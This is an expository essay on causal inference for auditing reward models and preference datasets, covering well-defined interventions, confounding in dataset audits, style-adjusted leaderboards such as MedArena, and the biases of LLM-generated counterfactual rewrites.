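Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, illustrates the argument with the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which John Snow traced to the water. "Does drinking water kill?" is too vague to answer. Lundberg adds one detail at a time until the question is whether a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September kills, compared with drinking only from other pumps. The question also specifies that the drinker gets no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts. Hernán advises adding such details "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

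The same vagueness can lead two careful analysts to different conclusions about how length affects the same judge's scores. Suppose that lengthening a response with content raises its score by 1 point and lengthening it with filler lowers it by 0.5. In a dataset where four fifths of the long responses are long because of content, the average effect is 0.7 points. If only a third are, the average effect is zero. One analyst would report that the judge prefers long responses, and the other that it is indifferent to length.

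Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that such effects are defined. In his view, the effect of a state such as obesity does not depend on how someone reached it, and anything else the method changed is a side effect of the method. People can sensibly ask how tyre pressure affects the ride, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the amount of air, its temperature or its volume.

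This comparison only partly works for text. Two similar tyres at the same pressure give much the same ride, however they reached that pressure. Two answers of 150 words can get very different scores, because the judge reads the words and doesn't just count them. To define the effect of length in Pearl's way, an analyst would have to specify which other properties of the response stay the same. Pearl makes a similar concession about obesity, saying that body mass index is a coarse proxy and that a list of many factors would describe obesity better. Hernán wants a precise description of the change and Pearl wants a precise model of what surrounds it, but an analyst of text has to do much the same work for either.

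Other epidemiologists think Hernán's standard is too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, under this standard, conditions such as obesity and hypertension could no longer count as causes. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in an *Authors' Reply* to critics, ask what makes an intervention well defined. Under one criterion Lundberg discusses, all versions of the intervention that fit its description must lead to the same outcome, or at least the same distribution of outcomes. Researchers can check this directly with a reward model by making the same change to a text in several ways and comparing the scores.

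### Changing helpfulness and nothing else

Reber and colleagues, who cite Hernán, accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable. They reply that the instruction to the rewriting model can specify the intervention in ordinary language. The instruction "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" leaves a lot open, but a longer version that also asks for "additional relevant information or clarification" makes the intended change clearer. They point out that changing the instruction also changes the attribute under study.

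This answers the complaint about vagueness well, although the instruction only partly specifies the change. Two language models may follow the same instruction differently, and the result also depends on the original responses. But researchers can publish the instruction, the name of the rewriting model and every rewritten response. Readers can then check what "more helpful" meant in practice, which they can't do for how each person in a health survey reached their weight.

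Even a clear instruction may change several attributes at once. For helpfulness, Reber and colleagues say that the two versions of a response should have the same writing style, sentiment and topic. But their more precise instruction requires new information, which makes the response more detailed and usually longer.

An answer is helpful because of its other properties, such as being correct, specific and relevant to the question. Two answers that matched in all of these would be equally helpful, so a rewriter cannot make an answer more helpful without changing at least one of them. For example, to make "Store it properly and use it soon" more helpful, a rewriter has to explain how to store basil, which adds detail. Writing "Stand the stems in water, not refrigerated" would keep the answer to seven words but still change what it tells the reader to do.

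Researchers can therefore treat the additional information as part of becoming more helpful. They then measure the total effect of several changes, which is reasonable. But if a reward model gives the rewrites higher scores, they can't conclude that it is responding to helpfulness, because it may only be responding to length or detail. If they instead keep the information, length and clarity fixed, they have almost nothing left to change.

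Other attributes are easier to isolate. A rewriter can make a film review start with a vowel by changing a word or two. Sentiment is somewhere in between. In one rewrite that Reber and colleagues print, a reviewer who gave a film "a 2 instead of a 1" now calls it "without a doubt the best movie". The rewriter reversed the opinion but left the rating alone, so the review no longer makes sense. Changing the rating too would have kept the review coherent, but also changed a fact in it.

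### Averages over different responses

Even a well-specified change can help one response and harm another, so analysts have to choose which responses to average over. Let W be 1 if a response has the target attribute and 0 if it lacks it. As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are the versions of the response with and without the attribute, and R is the score. Reber and colleagues use three averages, where E means the average over prompts and responses:

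Average treatment effect: ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Effect on responses that have the attribute: ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

Effect on responses that lack it: ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated and ATU for the average treatment effect on the untreated. The overall average weights them by how common each kind of response is:

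ATE = P(W = 1) · ATT + P(W = 0) · ATU

Suppose that detail adds 2 points to an answer to a how-to question and takes 1 point off an answer to a quick factual question. Writers mostly know this, so 80 per cent of the detailed responses in the dataset answer how-to questions, but only 20 per cent of the others do. Then

ATT = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4

ATU = 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4

If half of the responses are detailed, the ATE is 0.5. A developer who saw only this figure might instruct an assistant to add detail wherever it was missing, but the ATU is −0.4, so the average score of those responses would fall by 0.4 points. A developer who wanted to shorten the detailed responses would need the ATT, which shows that removing the detail would lower their scores by 1.4 points on average.

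Reber and colleagues report that the three can differ substantially in practice. They add that human preferences are often asymmetric, citing Kahneman and Tversky's work on decisions under risk, and that reward models' preferences might be too. Asymmetry can't explain the difference for a reward model that scores one response at a time, because such a model gives a text the same score whether someone reached it by adding detail or by removing it. If the rewrites are perfect, the model's ATT and ATU can differ only because the responses with the attribute differ from those without it, as in the example.

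### Overlap when the text determines the attribute

Analysts who have only existing responses and choices depend on overlap. If C stands for everything they adjust for, the condition is

0 < P(W = 1 | C) < 1

For every value of C that occurs, some responses must have the attribute and others must lack it. If all the responses to medical questions are polite, we can't learn from them how politeness affects the judge's preferences among medical answers.

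A list of control attributes might leave out something important, but the analyst can't fix this by adjusting for the whole text, for instance by giving all of it to a language model that predicts the judge's choices. The text determines whether the response is polite, so if C is the full text, the probability that W = 1 is always 0 or 1. The analyst would need to compare polite and impolite responses with the same C, but two responses with exactly the same words can't differ in politeness.

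Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that the analyst needs only part of the text. They divide the text into three parts. In a complaint to a bank, "please" and "thank you" may depend only on the writer's decision to be polite. The description of a mortgage depends only on the topic, and some phrases, such as a courteous remark about a particular employee, depend on both. The analyst can discard the part that depends only on politeness, because it doesn't influence anything else that affects the outcome. The remaining text no longer reveals for certain whether the complaint is polite.

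To avoid marking these parts by hand, Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict the outcome of each text twice, once as if it had the attribute and once as if it lacked it. They adjust for these two predictions instead of the text. A polite complaint and a rude one can have the same pair of predictions even though their words always differ. Another model uses the two predictions to estimate the probability that the text has the attribute. The final estimate combines this probability with the predicted outcomes, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the predictions.

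Like the ATT, the result is an average over the texts that have the attribute, but it measures only the attribute's direct effect because the phrases that depend on both the attribute and the topic are held fixed.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. In the setting with the most noise and confounding, where the true effect was 1, the method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.55 for an estimate that used the predicted outcomes alone. The method's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57 to 87 per cent of simulations, depending on the setting, though the simpler estimate's intervals almost never contained it.

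Gui and Veitch also applied it to real complaints about financial companies. Polite complaints were 4 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After the adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the chance of a timely response by 20 points. The true effect is unknown, though they note that a positive effect matches intuition.

The method depends on three assumptions, and preference data can violate each of them. One is that the text contains everything that influences both the attribute and the outcome. This would fail in the earlier example of medical experts who like jargon, unless the text revealed their expertise. Another is that readers recognise the attribute whenever the writer intended it, but annotators do not always perceive a text as detailed when a program or a writer would.

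The remaining assumption is that overlap holds once the analyst has discarded the part of the text that depends only on the attribute. This is plausible for politeness, since people can make the same complaint politely or rudely, but much less plausible for detail. The long basil answer includes the instruction to change the water every other day both because the writer wanted to be detailed and because the question was about basil. The method therefore keeps that instruction, and a text with several such instructions is certain to be detailed, so the violation of overlap is real and not just apparent. If the predictions are good enough, the estimated probability of having the attribute will be close to 0 or 1 for many responses, which will warn the analyst of the problem.

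## How confounding distorts audits of preference datasets

A dataset audit reports which attributes the labels in a preference dataset favour. Auditors usually have only the recorded choices, so they rely on regression and face its problems. Movva and colleagues audited seven widely used datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and reported enough detail to trace where confounding could enter.

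### From two texts to a coefficient

Movva and colleagues derive attributes from the responses instead of starting from a fixed list. They first use a language model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtract response B's embedding from response A's, which represents how the two responses differ in a form that people can't interpret.

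They then train a sparse autoencoder to make this record readable. The network has to reconstruct the 1,536 numbers from 32 features, of which only about four may differ from zero for a typical pair:

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a direction the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z is the amount by which this pair differs in that direction. z is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does. Because the network can use only a few features for each pair, it learns differences that recur in many pairs, such as one response using lists where the other uses paragraphs.

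Movva and colleagues then give GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is especially strong, and it generates a phrase describing the difference, such as "refuses user's request". To check the phrase, they have GPT-5-mini choose which response fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. They keep the phrase if these choices have a statistically significant correlation with z. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, and the average was 0.33. The phrases are therefore rough labels, and the researchers advise users to look at the pairs themselves before relying on a phrase.

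The last step is a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in word count as the only control:

P(A over B) = σ(α + βz + γ · difference in length)

They report the result as a change in win rate, which is a response's win rate when it has the feature minus its win rate when its rival has it. For refusals on Chatbot Arena, which they call LMArena, the change is −31 percentage points. Since the two win rates add to 100 per cent, a refusing response wins about 34.5 per cent of the time.

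### What the seven datasets favour

The seven datasets are Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and the data mixture used to train the open language model Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because correctness may dominate preferences between responses to them and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

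| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
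| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Movva and colleagues tested how much the features explain by putting all of them into one regression and measuring its AUC, the probability that the regression gives a higher chance of winning to a response that won than to one that lost. Guessing would score 0.5. The regression averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model they trained on the same labels.

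The gap between the features and the reward model varies a lot across datasets. On Chatbot Arena the features reach 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features capture nearly everything that this reward model could predict. On HH-RLHF the figures are 0.587 and 0.789, so most of what predicts those choices is missing from the feature list. Any missing attribute that varies with a listed feature can distort that feature's coefficient.

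Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also studied HH-RLHF, using ten language models trained as reward models. Adding measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best AUC from below 0.74 to 0.84. They found that each measure had a weak effect by itself and that combinations mattered more. An audit that tests one feature at a time could easily miss these combined effects.

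Movva and colleagues also compared their features with written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. At least one of the four most active features matched the explanation in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for four random features. This result suggests that the features describe things annotators notice. It is weaker evidence about what causes their choices, because the test ignored whether the annotator liked the attribute. A feature about sustainability, for example, counted as a match whether the annotator praised or criticised the mention of it. The researchers make no causal claim about their features.

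### How the responses came to differ

The sustainability coefficient for Community Alignment is easy to misread as a dislike of environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the losing responses raised sustainability when it had little to do with the question. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Another had asked how to build a website, and the losing response started with the choice of a web host that runs on renewable energy. A dislike of environmentalism would also be surprising because 75 per cent of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or on the left.

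The dataset's creators asked a model for "diverse values", and it sometimes produced variety by adding a value that the user hadn't asked about. In this dataset, mentioning sustainability and straying from the question therefore tend to go together.

Irrelevance could produce the whole effect. Suppose that annotators don't care about sustainability either way. Seven in ten of the responses that mention it stray from the question and win 26 per cent of the time, while the other three in ten stay on topic and win half the time. The overall win rate is

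0.7 × 26% + 0.3 × 50% = 33.2%

The rivals win the other 66.8 per cent, so the audit would report the −34-point change shown in the table. Controlling for length doesn't help, because an irrelevant answer can be as long as a relevant one.

Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect, though. In the third example the researchers print, the user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and the losing response names environmental concerns, which does answer the question. The size of the effect also differs between annotators with different politics, which would be odd if only relevance mattered, unless people with different politics also asked different questions.

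Chatbot Arena has a different problem, because its voters compare responses from two different models. A model that refuses often may also differ from its rivals in tone, accuracy or formatting, and the audit's regression has no term for which model wrote each response. Models also refuse in different ways. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave for refusing and found that Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics 92 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals. The coefficient for "refuses user's request" therefore depends on which models were in the arena when people voted.

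### Who asked and who judged

On Chatbot Arena, the person who votes also writes the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain formally why this matters, treating the prompt x and the two responses y and y′ as a treatment that the dataset assigns to a person. L(x; y, y′) is the label this person would give if they saw that combination, where 1 means they choose y. The aim is to learn the average of L for any combination, including those the person never saw.

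Recorded choices reveal this average if consistency holds and every combination has some chance of appearing, which is a form of overlap. There must also be unconfoundedness, meaning that the labels people would give are independent of the combinations they happen to see. Then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is how often people in general would choose y over y′, and the right side is how often the people who saw this pair did. The two sides can differ when people write their own prompts. Someone who asks for an explicit story probably wants one, so the votes on such requests come from an unusual group.

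HH-RLHF has an extreme form of this problem. Its crowdworkers judged one set of conversations for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the prompts in the two sets are very different. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with artificial labels for both criteria on both sets. They varied how often a judge's goal matched the type of prompt in their training data, from always, as in the original dataset, to half the time, as random assignment would give.

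When the judge's goal always matched the type of prompt in the training data, all three reward models tested predicted just under 55 per cent of choices correctly for judges whose goal did not match the prompt. Accuracy on these mismatched pairs rose as goal and prompt type matched less consistently in training. It rose further when the researchers gave the model a separate output for each goal and trained it to ignore the type of prompt. The researchers gave the models each judge's goal, which real datasets rarely record.

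Assigning prompts to people at random would remove this source of confounding, but it would not show which part of a response mattered. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that unconfoundedness concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. With random assignment, the equation gives the effect of replacing one whole response with another. The response about thrift shopping would still differ from the other response in both sustainability and relevance.

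To get from whole responses to attributes, they assume that a list of features Z captures everything in the texts that affects the choice. The effect of feature k is then the probability that a response with the feature beats one without it when the two match on all the others:

Effect of k = average over z of P(first response wins | first has k, second lacks k, both have other features z)

A value of 50 per cent means the feature makes no difference. The audit's regression compares responses that match only in length, so its figures equal this effect only if no other feature both affects preferences and varies with k. The pairs must also exist, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers that are both complete and succinct, which are rare because complete answers are usually long.

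The prompt can also change how much readers value a feature. For example, they want a summary to be more concise than a short story. Movva and colleagues compute their features from the responses without the prompt, which is one reason they could not separate sustainability from irrelevance. In a later check on HH-RLHF, they let embeddings of the responses interact with the prompt, and the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

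### Pooling datasets

Developers often mix several preference datasets before training, but Movva and colleagues warn that the labels may contradict each other. To compare datasets, they had GPT-5-mini mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it on HH-RLHF.

Pooling datasets in an audit can hide conflicts between them. Refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points on Chatbot Arena, while fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. If a developer combined equal numbers of these pairs and treated the two features as opposites, the average effect of refusing would be about +1.5 points. The developer might conclude that refusals hardly matter, even though they matter a lot in both datasets.

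Pooling datasets can also make a difference between people look like a difference between attributes. Suppose the use of lists varies between responses mainly in a dataset judged by the public, and the use of citations varies mainly in one judged by doctors. A larger pooled coefficient for citations might then mean that citations matter more than lists, or only that doctors have stronger preferences than the public.

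### Why do refusals lose?

The −31 points for refusals on Chatbot Arena come from a large dataset, and it would be unsurprising if users disliked refusals. Several hypotheses, listed below, could explain the figure, and more than one may be true.

| Hypothesis | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Voters dislike refusals as such | A refusal loses even to an equally useless answer |
| Voters want the content that the other response supplies | A refusal does no worse than any other answer without that content |
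| Voters dislike how models word their refusals | A polite, well-explained refusal loses less often |
| People who write such requests have unusual preferences | Other people, shown the same pairs, prefer the refusal more often |
| Models that refuse often are unpopular for other reasons | The effect shrinks when the same model wrote both responses |

Wording seems to account for part of the effect. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. Refusals with an explanation came closer to full compliance than direct refusals did on all seven measures of users' reactions, but most of the gap remained on six. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explaining infrequent refusals raised users' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

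In the same experiment, users were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinated answers, in which the system makes things up. This is consistent with people disliking refusals as such, but also with people wanting content, since an invented answer looks useful to someone who doesn't know it is false.

Movva and colleagues recalculated the Chatbot Arena ratings after reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50. Some models evidently refuse much more than others, as the last hypothesis requires. It is unknown whether voters also dislike those models for other reasons.

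The feature may also be broader than its name. It is active in 16 per cent of pairs, but when the researchers had a language model look for explicit refusals, it found them in only 8.8 per cent. They also report that voters almost always choose the complying response where the feature is strongest, but that the refusing response wins about a third of the time across all pairs. The −31 points therefore seem to average over flat refusals, which nearly always lose, and milder cases such as hedged or incomplete answers.

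Controlling for length complicates the figure further. Refusals are usually short because they are refusals, and voters may dislike them partly for being short. Holding length constant removes that part of the effect from the figure. It also means comparing refusals with compliant answers of the same length, and few answers that comply with a request for a story are only two sentences long.

### When the control removes part of the effect

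The sustainability coefficient is probably too large because the regression leaves out relevance. Adding controls can cause the opposite error, and leaderboards that adjust for style are the clearest example.

Scale AI describes response length, formatting and loading time as confounding factors to control for. This makes sense for loading time, which depends on things like connection speed, but length and formatting are part of the model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which introduced the length correction that Hu and colleagues later criticised, calls length a mediator instead. It fits a regression to an automated judge's choices, then predicts what the judge would choose if the two answers had the same length. The correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected ranking therefore predicts human rankings better, but it doesn't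 show what would happen if someone shortened the longer answer.

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS presented Chatbot Arena's own adjustment as a way to separate the effect of writing style from that of content. The team was more cautious when it extended the method to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, where Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis "remains observational" and that positive sentiment may go along with better answers.

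A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that judges care only about detail, and that each extra unit adds 0.6 to the log-odds of winning. Model A's answers have one unit more detail than model B's, and also one unit more bold text because there is more to organise. Among answers from the same model, one more unit of bold text goes with half a unit more detail. The analyst includes bold text and a rating for each model, but has no measure of detail. Ignoring a small correction for the logistic formula,

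Coefficient of bold text = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

A's lead in the adjusted ratings = 0.6 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

The adjustment has removed half of A's lead. A wins about 65 per cent of its comparisons with B, but the leaderboard would put the figure at 57 per cent once style is equal. The judges ignored style, but the adjustment attributed the effect of detail to bold text and subtracted that effect from A's score.

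In its "Confounder analysis", *MedArena* made a similar adjustment to 1,571 choices by clinicians. The table shows the resulting coefficients. The last column gives a response's chance of winning when it is one standard deviation ahead on the attribute and the comparison would otherwise be even.

| Attribute | Coefficient | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
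| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Before adjustment, clinicians favoured longer responses, with a median length of 4,386 characters for preferred responses and 3,804 for the others. After adjustment, length was no longer statistically significant, and *MedArena* concludes that it does not meaningfully contribute to how clinicians perceive quality.

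This conclusion is too strong. The interval for length includes effects large enough to raise an even chance to 58 per cent. The models also differ a lot in how much they write, and the regression counts any advantage a model gets from consistently writing more as part of its skill rating. The length coefficient reflects only the variation that remains after accounting for the models and their formatting.

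About a third of the 153 explanations that clinicians wrote mentioned depth and detail, more than any other reason. Since length was not significant, *MedArena* infers that clinicians must mean something subtler than more text. That may be right, but clinicians might simply want more information. This would produce much the same results if detailed answers are usually longer and contain more bold text, and bold text is a better indicator of information than length is.

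The opposite signs for bold text and lists also call for caution. *MedArena* counts a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk comes before a space. If its program applies this rule literally, it misses numbered lists and counts many bold phrases as list items, because Markdown, the usual formatting code, puts asterisks at the end of bold text.

The adjustment changed the ranking of models only modestly. Ratings with and without it had a correlation of 0.96. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1,139 to 1,093, behind GPT-4o at 1,110, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 882 to 932. These changes are about as large as the uncertainty in each rating. These results support *MedArena*'s claim that style does not drive the overall order, although neither ranking is necessarily correct.

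### What correlational audits are good for

Some developers don't need to know why people chose as they did, because a reward model can learn a feature whether or not that feature influenced people's choices. A reward model trained on Community Alignment might learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. The −34 points are a useful warning for a developer who wants to prevent this, and they would be just as useful if irrelevance explained the whole effect. Movva and colleagues recommend audits for this purpose.

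An audit can also rule out some explanations without collecting new data. Movva and colleagues suspected that responses avoiding sexual content lost on Chatbot Arena only because many of them were refusals. They removed every pair with an explicit refusal, and the effect stayed at −14 points.

The strongest evidence for such audits is the relabelling experiment on Chatbot Arena, which raised the reward model's accuracy on safety tests by 37 percentage points. Because the researchers changed the labels and kept the responses the same, the result supports the causal conclusion that the original labels on those pairs were one reason the reward model favoured unsafe answers.

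We can learn little about the annotators from this experiment. Every hypothesis in the table about refusals predicts the same improvement, because reversing a label has the same effect on the reward model whatever the annotator's reason for choosing. The experiment also doesn't show that refusal was the important difference between the responses, since reversing a label reverses what the reward model learns from every difference between them. The researchers compared the result only with training on the original labels, so a simpler method of finding unsafe choices might have worked as well.

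A developer who wants to do more than reverse the labels may need to know the voters' reasons. If voters mainly dislike curt or moralising refusals, reversing their votes would teach the reward model to favour them. The developer would do better to write more considerate refusals and ask people to vote again. If voters want the content the model withheld, better wording will not change many votes, and the developer has to decide whether to overrule the voters.

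## Rewriting a response to isolate one attribute

To find out whether a reward model rewards lists, an analyst can rewrite the list in an answer as a paragraph and compare the scores of the two versions. This avoids having to find a second answer that matches the first in everything else. Language models can now do this rewriting cheaply. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each.

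### The method step by step

The analyst first labels each response as having the target attribute (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0). A language model then receives the response with an instruction to switch the attribute and, in the words of the prompt that Reber and colleagues used, "change *nothing* else". The reward model scores the original and the rewrite. The analyst then subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it:

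d = R(original) − R(rewrite), if the original has the attribute

d = R(rewrite) − R(original), if the original lacks it

Averaging d over all responses gives the single-rewrite estimate of the average treatment effect. Averaging only over the originals with the attribute estimates the ATT, and averaging only over those without it estimates the ATU.

Suppose an answer about storing basil uses a list and scores 3.2, but scores 2.9 when rewritten as a paragraph. An answer about wine stains is a paragraph and scores 2.0, but scores 2.5 when rewritten as a list. The list versions score 0.3 and 0.5 higher, so the estimated effect of using a list is the average, 0.4. Comparing the two original answers would give 1.2, mostly because the basil answer is better in other ways.

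Rewriting removes this confounding because it compares two versions of the same answer. Both respond to the same prompt, and they share everything the rewriter leaves unchanged, including attributes that nobody thought to measure, which a regression can't adjust for. The rewriter can also produce combinations that the dataset lacks, such as a rude answer to a medical question.

But the rewriter may change more than the target attribute. Suppose it corrected a typo in the answer about wine stains while turning it into a list, and the correction added 0.2 points. The list then accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.5-point gain. Rewriting avoids confounding from the way the original responses came to differ, but other changes the rewriter habitually makes can still bias the estimate.

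### From human editors to language models

The method began with human editors. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different. An editor might make a rude waiter friendly and leave the lobster and the decor unchanged. Starting from 2,299 reviews, they produced 15,089 texts covering food, service, ambiance and noise. Five other crowdworkers labelled every aspect of each text, and for 99 per cent of the edits the majority label matched the editor's goal.

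Researchers could use the edits to test methods of explaining language models against something close to a correct answer. Most of the methods did badly, and almost all did worse than a simple baseline that replaced the edited review with another that seemed to have the same aspect labels.

Human editing also has side effects. Many of the edits changed much of the text, and the labels covered what the reviews said about the restaurant but not their length or style.

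In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT do the editing. They told it which aspect to change and which to hold fixed, then used the rewrites to estimate how each change affected the star ratings that five models predicted for reviews. The table shows how far these estimates were from those based on the human edits, averaged over three measures of distance.

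| Source of the altered review | Average error |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 |
| Best method of finding a similar existing review | 0.52 |
| Random existing review with the desired label | 0.66 |

Model-written edits were therefore a much better substitute for human ones than existing reviews were, though they were not equivalent.

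The analyst's instruction to the rewriter determines whether the comparison measures an attribute's direct or total effect. Gat and colleagues use the example of a patient's message that mentions a cough and a sore throat the cough may have caused. To measure the cough's direct effect on a diagnosis, the analyst should tell the rewriter to remove the cough but keep the sore throat, while for the total effect the rewriter should be free to remove both.

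Gat and colleagues proved that estimates from rewrites meant to isolate one attribute always rank the effects of different changes correctly if the model's predictions for the rewrites match, on average, its predictions for perfect counterfactuals. Side effects of rewriting can break this condition, and Gat and colleagues did not correct for them. Reber and colleagues applied rewriting to reward models and added a correction that involves rewriting each response a second time.

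### How rewrites go wrong

Reber and colleagues print many of GPT-4o's rewrites with their scores, and these show several kinds of failure.

Sometimes the rewrite doesn't change the target attribute. GPT-4o was asked to write a less helpful version of a summary of Jesus's conversation with a woman at a well, but it apparently returned the summary unchanged, since the score stayed the same to five decimal places. Each such failure counts as zero effect in the average, so if a fifth of the rewrites fail this way and the rest are perfect, the estimate will be about a fifth too small.

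The most predictable side effect of rewriting is that it also corrects and polishes the text. A film review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" came back with correct spelling, although the instruction concerned only its first letter. When asked to lengthen an informal answer about video games that began without a capital letter, GPT-4o also standardized the capitals and polished the opening sentence, so the new version's higher score can't be attributed to length alone.

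Rewrites can also add, remove or reverse content. When GPT-4o was asked to make the two-word answer "Horse racing" less helpful, it wrote a full sentence explaining what horse racing is. It made a description of a criminal justice degree more negative by changing "able to" to "unable to", which also made the description false.

Some responses don't have the attribute in any meaningful sense. One assistant replied to a question about folding clothes by asking whether the user wanted them all the same size or perfectly square. This question is neutral, but the analysts' labels were binary, and it was labelled negative. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive, then rewrote that version to be negative. The result asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

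The rewriter may also answer a question instead of rewriting it. In one response, the assistant said it did not understand the term "task rabbit" and asked the user to clarify. When asked to make this response more positive, the rewriter explained what Task Rabbit is. Reber and colleagues noticed this problem early and added an instruction not to answer questions, but the example shows that the instruction did not always work.

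A few bad rewrites can greatly affect the average. Among the ten sentiment rewrites of assistant responses that Reber and colleagues print, the degree and Task Rabbit examples have the two largest score changes. The false description of the degree lowered its score from 0.107 to 0.039, and explaining Task Rabbit raised the score from 0.077 to 0.108. An analyst would count both changes as evidence that the reward model gives higher scores to positive sentiment.

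### The bias of the single-rewrite estimate

Side effects can cancel out rather than bias the estimate, because they enter it with opposite signs when the rewriter adds the attribute and when it removes it. Let t be the true average effect of the attribute and p the share of responses that have it. Let c₁ be the average gain in score from side effects when the rewriter removes the attribute, and c₀ the average gain when it adds the attribute. Either gain can be negative, for instance if the rewriter tends to lose useful content.

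For simplicity, suppose that t is the same for both groups. When an original has the attribute, its rewrite scores t points lower because the attribute is gone and c₁ points higher because of side effects. The average difference is

R(original) − R(rewrite) = t − c₁

When an original lacks the attribute, the rewrite gains both t and c₀:

R(rewrite) − R(original) = t + c₀

Weighting the two groups by their size gives

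Estimate = p(t − c₁) + (1 − p)(t + c₀) = t − p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₀

If t differs between the groups, the result is the same with t as the weighted average of the two effects.

The errors cancel when p·c₁ = (1 − p)·c₀. In the simplest case, the rewriter improves all responses equally and half the responses in the dataset have the attribute. The table shows what happens in other cases when the true effect is 0.3 points.

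| Situation | p | c₁ | c₀ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains, half have the attribute | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Equal gains, most have it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Equal gains, few have it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Unequal gains that happen to cancel | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Responses with the attribute have more errors to correct | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.10 |

In the last row, the estimate even has the wrong sign. The original confounding has come back in a different form, because responses with the attribute contained more typing errors and so gained more when the rewriter corrected them.

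Balancing the dataset so that p = 0.5 keeps the estimated overall average correct if the gains are equal, but the estimated ATT and ATU can still be wrong. In the first row, the analyst would estimate an ATT of −0.1 and an ATU of 0.7, although both are 0.3. A developer who relied on this ATU would expect more than twice the true benefit from adding the attribute. The analyst might also conclude that the reward model treats adding the attribute differently from removing it, when the whole gap comes from tidying.

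Reber and colleagues produced this bias deliberately. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel changed a reward model's score. The effect should be about zero. The misspelled review quoted above scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typing errors, scored −5.6, so c₁ was about 2 for this review. Reviews that began with a consonant had no added errors, so c₀ was small. As the researchers misspelled a larger share of words, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, as if beginning with a vowel lowered the score.

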